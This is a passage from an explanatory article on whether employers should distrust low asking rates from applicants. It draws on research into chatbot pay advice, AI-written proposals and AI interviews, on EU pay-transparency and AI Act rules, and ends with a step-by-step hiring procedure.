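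The advice can differ by ethnicity as well as gender. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White and mixed-ethnicity users than to White users with the same qualifications.

A model may suggest lower pay without rating the person's ability lower. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put models in the employer's position and gave them identical résumés for men and women. The models rated the women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. Some recommended about 89 cents for women for every dollar for men. If chatbots that advise applicants behave in the same way, an employer could read a woman's low rate as a sign of low ability even though the chatbot that suggested it had not rated her ability lower.

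The differences in advice are well documented, but their effect on hiring is not. Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice. A user who tells the chatbot about their current pay or other offers may also get a different figure.

If people do follow a chatbot's advice on what to ask for, asking rates should become less informative for men as well as women. A chatbot has only what the user types, so it can hardly adjust its figure for ability that doesn't show in the user's experience and qualifications. In the earlier model, each dollar off the asking rate meant one dollar less in expected ability. If half of the applicants switched to chatbot figures that varied as widely as everybody else's rates but were unrelated to hidden ability, each dollar off would mean only 50 cents less in expected ability, and the cheaper applicant would become the better choice.

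### When written applications stop revealing ability

An employer who can no longer learn much from an applicant's writing might give more weight to the asking rate. Freelancer.com is the best place to look for this effect, because Galdin and Silbert have data from the site before and after language models made tailored proposals almost effortless to write.

In Galdin and Silbert's account, written proposals worked like schooling in Spence's model. More able workers found it easier to put effort into an application, so they put in more and sent better proposals. Employers couldn't see the effort, but they could see whether a proposal dealt with the details of the job. Before ChatGPT, workers who sent the very best proposals were nearly four times as likely to be hired as the average applicant. Employers valued signs that a worker had read the post and understood the task, but there was no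 clear evidence that they valued good English or a professional tone for its own sake. A worker can paste the same polished proposal into every application, so polish is poor evidence of effort on any particular job.

In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with the tool scored an average of 11.9 on a scale from 0 to 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the tool, those from workers who had spent more time on the application tended to score lower. An employer who still took a well-tailored proposal as a sign of effort would often have been wrong.

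Testing whether employers then relied more on bids requires knowing how they were already using them. Suppose employers behave as if each extra dollar in a bid makes a worker 60 cents less attractive. They may simply not care much about money, or they may count the full dollar as a cost but also take it as a sign of 40 cents' worth of extra ability. Hiring decisions alone don't show which explanation is right, but a low bid is a bad sign only under the second.

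Galdin and Silbert's solution is to first infer workers' costs from their bids, using data on how a worker's chance of being hired changes with the bid. Suppose a worker who bids $100 has a 4% chance of being hired, and bidding a dollar more would lower that chance by 0.08 percentage points. The extra dollar is worth 4 cents on average, but asking for it risks losing the profit on the job, which is $100 minus the worker's cost. If $100 is the worker's best possible bid, the gain equals the expected loss, so the cost must be $50. The time a worker spends on the application reveals their ability in a similar way, because workers who find effort easier put in more of it.

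If we know the costs and abilities of many workers, we can calculate what a well-informed employer would conclude about ability from any combination of bid and proposal. The rest of the employer's response to the bid must be dislike of paying. This would answer the question about low bids, but Galdin and Silbert assume that employers judge ability without looking at the bid, so they attribute the whole response to price.

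Their simpler estimates, which do not depend on that assumption, offer a rough check. If employers had begun to distrust low bids after losing the information in proposals, bidding lower should have helped workers less. But a bid that was $10 lower raised a worker's odds of being chosen over a given competitor by about 11% both before ChatGPT and in postings from late March 2024 onward. Employers paid less attention to proposals but showed no sign of becoming more suspicious of low bids. The check isn't conclusive, because they could have become both more suspicious and keener to save money.

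A moderate increase in suspicion of low bids would have been reasonable. Before ChatGPT, proposal scores had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, so they accounted for about 30% of the variation in it. Without that information, employers can infer more about ability from the bid. If proposals reflect workers' costs only through ability, Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that a worker whose cost is $10 lower is worth about $1.00 less than another worker with an equally good proposal. When proposals reveal nothing, the difference rises by about 40%, to the $1.40 calculated earlier, but is still far less than the $10 saved.

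In the simulation in which proposals carry no information, abler workers lost jobs to less able ones, but workers' costs mattered too.

| Change in chance of being hired | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +39% |

Able workers with high costs lost the most, because they could neither prove their ability nor compete on price. Even able workers with low costs lost, because employers could no longer tell them from other low-cost workers. The 39% increase for weak workers with high costs started from a very low level. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent any time writing.

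The decline in the value of proposals was observed, while these shifts in hiring come from a model. The model depends on higher-ability workers having somewhat higher costs. If they had lower costs, competition on price would favour them, and employers would lose much less by ignoring proposals.

### When an interview measures ability directly

Employers have less reason to guess at ability from a low rate if they can measure ability directly. Thorough interviews used to be too expensive to give to more than a few finalists, but software can now interview every applicant.

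*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how recruiters use the results of AI interviews. On the recruitment platform micro1, which employs two of the researchers, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an interview with an AI system that asked follow-up questions and rated each skill. Some recruiters saw a report of the interview along with the résumé, and others saw only the résumé and an automated score for it. A hiring manager then interviewed the candidates each group had shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports.

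The manager passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. With only 140 finalists, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. In a second experiment, with a live vacancy and 34,493 applicants, the difference was 20 percentage points, but chance could explain it (p = 0.149).

Recruiters who saw the report chose people whose résumé scores were about 5.6 points lower out of 100, but who were 25 percentage points more likely to have at least a mid-level rating in every skill tested. Recruiters therefore relied less on résumés, an indirect sign of ability, once they had a more direct one. They had good reason to, because about 21% of the interviewed applicants in the second experiment listed a required skill on their résumé but could not show any knowledge of it.

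The AI interview helped most with candidates who had little experience. Aka and colleagues used past data from the platform to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the AI interview raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) followed applicants for technology jobs for a year, which came closer to measuring how well they do at work than checking whether they pass another interview. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same interviews. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' scores, or measures taken from the CV, at predicting whether applicants had found jobs and how senior those jobs were. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day,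 and a strong or weak first answer influenced how they scored the rest.

The largest experiment varied only who conducted the interview. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes.

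AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). These figures are for all applicants, and the last two are almost equal, so people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for 30 days as those who started after a human one. The AI interviews apparently helped recruiters find more suitable people.

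An interview has to be fairly accurate to make much difference to what a low rate implies about ability. Suppose again that each dollar off the rate means one dollar less in expected ability. An interview score whose correlation with ability is 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variation in ability, and among applicants with the same score, each dollar off still means about 86 cents less. With a correlation of 0.7, it means about 67 cents less. In both cases, the cheaper of two applicants with equal scores is the better choice, but the lower rate is still some evidence of lower ability.

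None of these experiments tested whether recruiters or screeners pay less attention to asking rates after an interview. Aka and colleagues' finding about résumé scores makes it likely that they do, but a recruiter might treat a figure in euros differently from a score.

Interviews also change who remains in the applicant pool. About 75% of the people Aka and colleagues invited did not finish the 30- to 40-minute interview. Avery and colleagues found that asking applicants to record answers to set questions cut the share who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded version. An employer who uses interviews to measure ability better may therefore have fewer able people to hire.

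The order of the steps also matters. If a screener deducts points for a low rate before deciding whom to interview, some able applicants who ask for less will never get to show what they can do.

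## Deciding when to ask for a rate and what to do with a low one

An employer can choose what to tell applicants before they name a rate, when to look at the rate, and what to do if it is low. Platforms often make the first two choices for employers when they design their forms. Each choice affects what a low rate means.

### Telling applicants what the job pays

Publishing a budget or pay range removes one reason for a low asking rate that has nothing to do with ability, because applicants no longer have to guess what the job is worth. On Hired.com, women stopped asking for less than similar men once the site suggested a typical figure in the salary box.

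The drawback for the employer is that applicants move their asking rates towards the published budget. Many newcomers in Ahmed and colleagues' study asked for the full budget although they would have accepted less. If the budget is a single figure, an automated screener can also compare each asking rate with it. A developer who asks for €300 is €100 below a budget of €400, but within a range of €300 to €420.

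An employer can instead describe the level of worker it wants and leave the price to applicants. *Sorting through Cheap Talk* (Horton, Johari and Kircher, 2024) tested this on a large online labour market. Between July and December 2013, the platform made 50,877 employers choose one of three labels for their hourly jobs. "Entry level" meant the employer wanted the lowest rates, "intermediate" meant it wanted a mix of experience and value, and "expert" meant it would pay more for the most experienced workers. The platform showed workers the labels of only some of these employers, chosen at random.

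The label is cheap talk, so an employer with a simple job could choose "expert" to attract better applicants. In Horton and colleagues' model, those applicants would also ask for higher rates, so employers do better by choosing honestly if they differ enough in how much they value ability. To check for lying, the platform told some employers in advance that workers would see their choice and told others that workers would not. Both groups chose the three labels in similar proportions.

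Other employers chose a label without knowing whether workers would see it. The table shows what changed when workers did.

| Effect of showing the label | Entry level | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' past earnings on the platform | −18% | +5% | +7% |
| Applicants' hourly bids | −13% | +4% | +10% |
| Hourly rates on applicants' profiles | −5% | +4% | +4% |

Different people applied, but that explains only part of the change in bids. A worker's profile rate stays the same from job to job, and applicants' profile rates changed much less than their bids at the top and bottom levels. Horton and colleagues therefore also compared bids by the same worker. They estimate that a worker who would ask for $20 on an entry-level job with the label hidden would ask for about $18 with it visible. On an expert job, the same worker would ask for about $21.60 with the label hidden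 and $23.20 with it visible.

The worker is equally able whether bidding $18 or $23.20. A client who advertises for the lowest rates and then distrusts low bids is therefore reacting partly to its own advertisement. This matters less when comparing applicants for one job, since they have all seen the same label. But a screener that learns from bids across many jobs could mistake a response to the label for a difference in ability.

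Employers seem to have gained from the labels. Entry-level jobs drew about 3% fewer applications, but there was no sign that employers filled fewer jobs. Hired workers' wages fell by 3.9% on entry-level jobs and rose by 4.6% on expert jobs. Across all jobs, employers bought 4.6% more hours from the workers they hired. Horton and colleagues take the extra hours as a sign of better matches, because employers decide how many hours to buy. Lower wages could explain the increase on entry-level jobs, but employers also bought about 3% more hours on expert jobs, where wages had risen.

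The platform later showed the labels on all such jobs. *Cheap Talk Messages for Market Design* (Horton, Johari and Kircher, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the share of employers choosing each label stayed fairly stable afterwards, which suggests the labels kept their meaning.

The main argument against labelling a job "expert" is that the same worker asks for about 7% more on seeing the label, so an employer should use it only if the job needs unusual ability.

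### Judging ability before looking at pay

An employer can assess applicants before looking at pay. The closest experiment, reported in *How Do Employers Use Compensation History* (Barach and Horton, 2020), covered 5,922 employers who posted hourly jobs on an online labour market during two weeks in late 2014. It hid applicants' past hourly wages from about half of the employers and showed the rest the wage for each earlier job. Both groups could see the applicant's current bid, ratings and total hours worked.

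| | Past wages visible | Past wages hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Applications opened per job | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Average past wage of applicants contacted | $11.09 | $10.56 |
| Average past wage of workers hired | $10.33 | $9.00 |
| Average bid of workers hired | $11.77 | $10.53 |
| Jobs filled | 40% | 43% |

Employers who could not see applicants' past wages contacted people who had earned 5% less than those contacted by employers who could, though chance could explain this difference. The people they hired had earned 13% less. (In Barach and Horton's 2017 draft, these figures were 7% and 16%.) Employers who could not see past wages also questioned about 13% more applicants, apparently to replace some of the missing information.

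Barach and Horton call the shift towards cheaper workers bargain hunting. An example shows why employers who know less would choose cheaper people. Suppose the average applicant's work is worth $15 an hour. One applicant bids $8 and has a history of low wages, and another bids $12 and has a history of high wages.

| | Applicant bidding $8 | Applicant bidding $12 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value, past wages visible | $12.00 | $18.00 |
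| Expected gain | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Estimated value, past wages hidden | $13.50 | $16.50 |
| Expected gain | $5.50 | $4.50 |

Without the wage histories, the employer has less reason to think that either applicant is far from average, so its estimates of their value move closer together. The gap in expected value shrinks from $6 to $3, while the bids are still $4 apart, so the cheaper applicant becomes the better choice.

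The result is also evidence that employers did not strongly distrust low bids. With past wages hidden, the bid was one of the best remaining clues to what other employers had thought of a worker. If employers had strongly distrusted low bids, they should have moved towards more expensive applicants, but they moved towards cheaper ones.

Hiding past wages did not clearly lead to worse hires. Employers rated 61% of contracts a success when past wages were hidden and 59% when they were visible, though these figures are too imprecise to rule out a modest fall in quality. The extra questions employers asked when wages were hidden may have helped them avoid weak workers. When the platform restored the wage histories, employers went back to asking fewer questions, so they may not have thought the extra effort worthwhile.

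Past pay can mislead employers because it partly reflects luck, such as the state of the job market when someone started work. Mask (2021), in *Salary History Bans and Healing Scars from Past Recessions*, studied Americans who started their careers when unemployment was high and were still earning less years later. State laws against asking about past pay raised their hourly wages by 3.4%, so their low past pay had been holding them back.

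Hiding the current asking rate is different because the rate is the price. An employer who never sees it can't work out what it would gain from a hire, and may interview people it can't afford. But if one person rates the work samples without knowing the rates, and someone else then subtracts each rate from the estimated value, a low rate can't influence the rating and the employer loses no information. If the employer has good evidence that low rates still predict weaker work among people with equal ratings, it can adjust for that once, at the end.

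A platform can also remove applicants above the employer's maximum without displaying anyone's rate. With an automated screener, the employer can leave the rate out of the text the model reads and subtract it separately. Past invoices or project totals may still reveal the rate, so the employer should audit the screener after making the change.

Barach and Horton's experiment doesn't show how well this would work, since all the employers in it could see the bids from the start.

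### Asking for an explanation

When a tender appears abnormally low, Article 69 of the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement requires the public authority to ask the bidder to explain the price. The bidder might point to an efficient method or unusually favourable conditions. The authority may reject the tender only if the evidence does not satisfactorily account for the low price. However, it must reject a tender that is abnormally low because the bidder breaks environmental, social or labour law. The directive does not define "abnormally low" as a percentage.

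Suppose a city expects to pay €400,000 to renovate a school and receives tenders of €390,000, €410,000 and €280,000. It asks the third builder to explain its price. If the builder shows that it already owns the scaffolding and has a crew free between contracts, the city has no grounds for rejecting the price. If the builder left out the roof, the city can reject the tender.

The rule applies even to a price of zero. In Tax-Fin-Lex (2020), a company offered a Slovenian ministry free access to a legal database. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ministry could not reject the offer automatically and first had to ask for an explanation. A free contract can give the bidder a reference or a way into a new market. An able newcomer might work cheaply for a first review for the same reason.

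A private client can also ask first, but this works less well with individual workers. A builder can support its price with invoices and wage records, but a freelancer may be charging little because the rent is overdue, which is hard to document and unwise to reveal to a client who could use it to push the rate lower. Any freelancer can also claim to be unusually efficient. An authority usually checks bidders' competence separately, so it asks about price mainly to find out whether the bidder can deliver at that price, whereas a client who distrusts a low rate is worried about the worker's competence.

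Questions about the job are more useful than questions about the freelancer's motives. The client can ask what the rate includes, how many days a week the freelancer is available and whether the rate will stay the same for the whole contract. A freelancer who has misunderstood the job usually wants to find out before starting, so both sides have a reason to be honest. The client should put the same questions to everyone on the shortlist and let them revise their rates.

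### Paying for a short test

A sample of work can settle a doubt about ability, which an explanation can't do. Suppose the company in the opening case values the €400 developer's work at €450 a day, a gain of €50. It thinks the €300 developer's work is equally likely to be worth €450 or €250, for a gain of €150 or a loss of €50. The average gain is also €50, so the company has no reason to prefer either developer.

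A three-day paid test of the €300 developer would cost €900 in fees and perhaps €600 in staff time. Assuming the test is always accurate, the company hires this developer if they pass and the other one if they fail.

| | Expected gain over 125 days | After paying for the test |
|---|---|---|
| No test | €6,250 | €6,250 |
| Test that is always right | €12,500 | €11,000 |
| Test that is right four times out of five | €10,000 | €8,500 |

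The test is worth its cost even if it is wrong a fifth of the time, because the company can still choose the other developer after a fail. Rejecting the €300 developer without a test would give up the chance to hire a capable developer at the lower rate.

A test like this would cost more than a $50 data-entry job, so the client can instead give the newcomer a small first batch and send more if the work is good. For a longer contract, a clause that lets the client leave after two weeks serves much the same purpose, if problems show up by then and a replacement is easy to find.

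Testing only people with low rates would put an extra hurdle in front of any group that tends to ask for less. Giving everyone on the shortlist the same test costs more, but it avoids this problem and shows whether the expensive candidates are worth their rates.

### What the law requires

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 regulates two of these choices for employees. According to Mondaq, applicants have a right to learn the starting pay or its range before they agree to a contract, for example in the job advertisement or before the interview. Employers also may not ask applicants about their salary history, as Lockton's *EU Enacts Pay Transparency Directive to Address Equity* explains. Lockton adds that member states had until 7 June 2026 to bring their laws into line with the Directive, and that those laws may differ from it.

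The Directive does not ban asking applicants what they expect to earn, so an "expected salary" box remains lawful under it. Since its purpose is to let applicants negotiate with good information, an employer should give the salary range before asking. Like the Directive, California's labour code forbids employers to ask about salary history, but it expressly allows them to ask about expectations.

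Most EU countries missed the deadline. By 18 September 2026, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully adopted the rules, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026). Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted part of them. A directive generally binds private employers only through national law, so employers in the 22 late countries have to check what their own law already requires.

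The Directive covers people in an employment relationship under national law, including platform workers who have one, as Chambers' *The EU Pay Transparency Directive* notes. A genuinely self-employed developer would normally fall outside it.

Paying employees whatever they ask for can also cause legal trouble after hiring. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in February 2023 that an employer could not justify paying a woman less than a male colleague for the same work by arguing that he had negotiated better. An employer who accepts a low salary request should therefore compare it with what colleagues doing equal work earn.

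Annex III of the EU's AI Act of 2024 classes hiring software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The heading of that entry includes "access to self-employment", so a freelance marketplace's screener probably counts too. Companies that supply such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers who use one must assign competent people to supervise it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using it. The Act does not forbid a screener from considering asking rates.

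The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027, so employers should check the date in the current consolidated text.

### A decision sequence for the €300 freelancer

The company in the opening case could proceed as follows.

1. **Check the budget before posting.** Find out what comparable developers charge, and correct the €400 budget if it is far from the market rate. Publish the figure and describe the work in enough detail for developers to price it.
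2. **Keep the rates out of the first assessment.** Remove anyone above the maximum the company can pay. Leave the rates out of what the screener and the reviewers see.
3. **Estimate what each developer's work is worth per day.** Use work samples, references and an interview, and include the cost of supervision and corrections. If the €300 developer lacks a skill the job requires, reject the application for that reason.
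4. **Compare the gains.** The €300 developer is the better choice unless their work is worth over €100 a day less than the other developer's. In Agan and colleagues' experiment, even recruiters who marked applicants down for low past pay did so by less than the expected saving.
5. **Ask both developers about the job.** Confirm what the rate includes, when they are available and whether the rate will hold for six months. Let them correct a mistake.
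6. **Test ability if the answer could change the decision.** Give both developers the same short paid task, or include a clause that lets the company leave after two weeks. Skip the test if the company would hire the same person whatever the result.
7. **Consider paying more than €300.** If the remaining worry is that the developer will leave for better-paid work, a better rate may help. At €340 a day, the company would spend €5,000 more over the contract and still save €7,500 compared with the other developer.
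8. **Hire the developer with the larger expected gain.** Record both rates, the assessments made without them and how the work turned out, so that the company has some evidence of its own the next time a low rate arrives.
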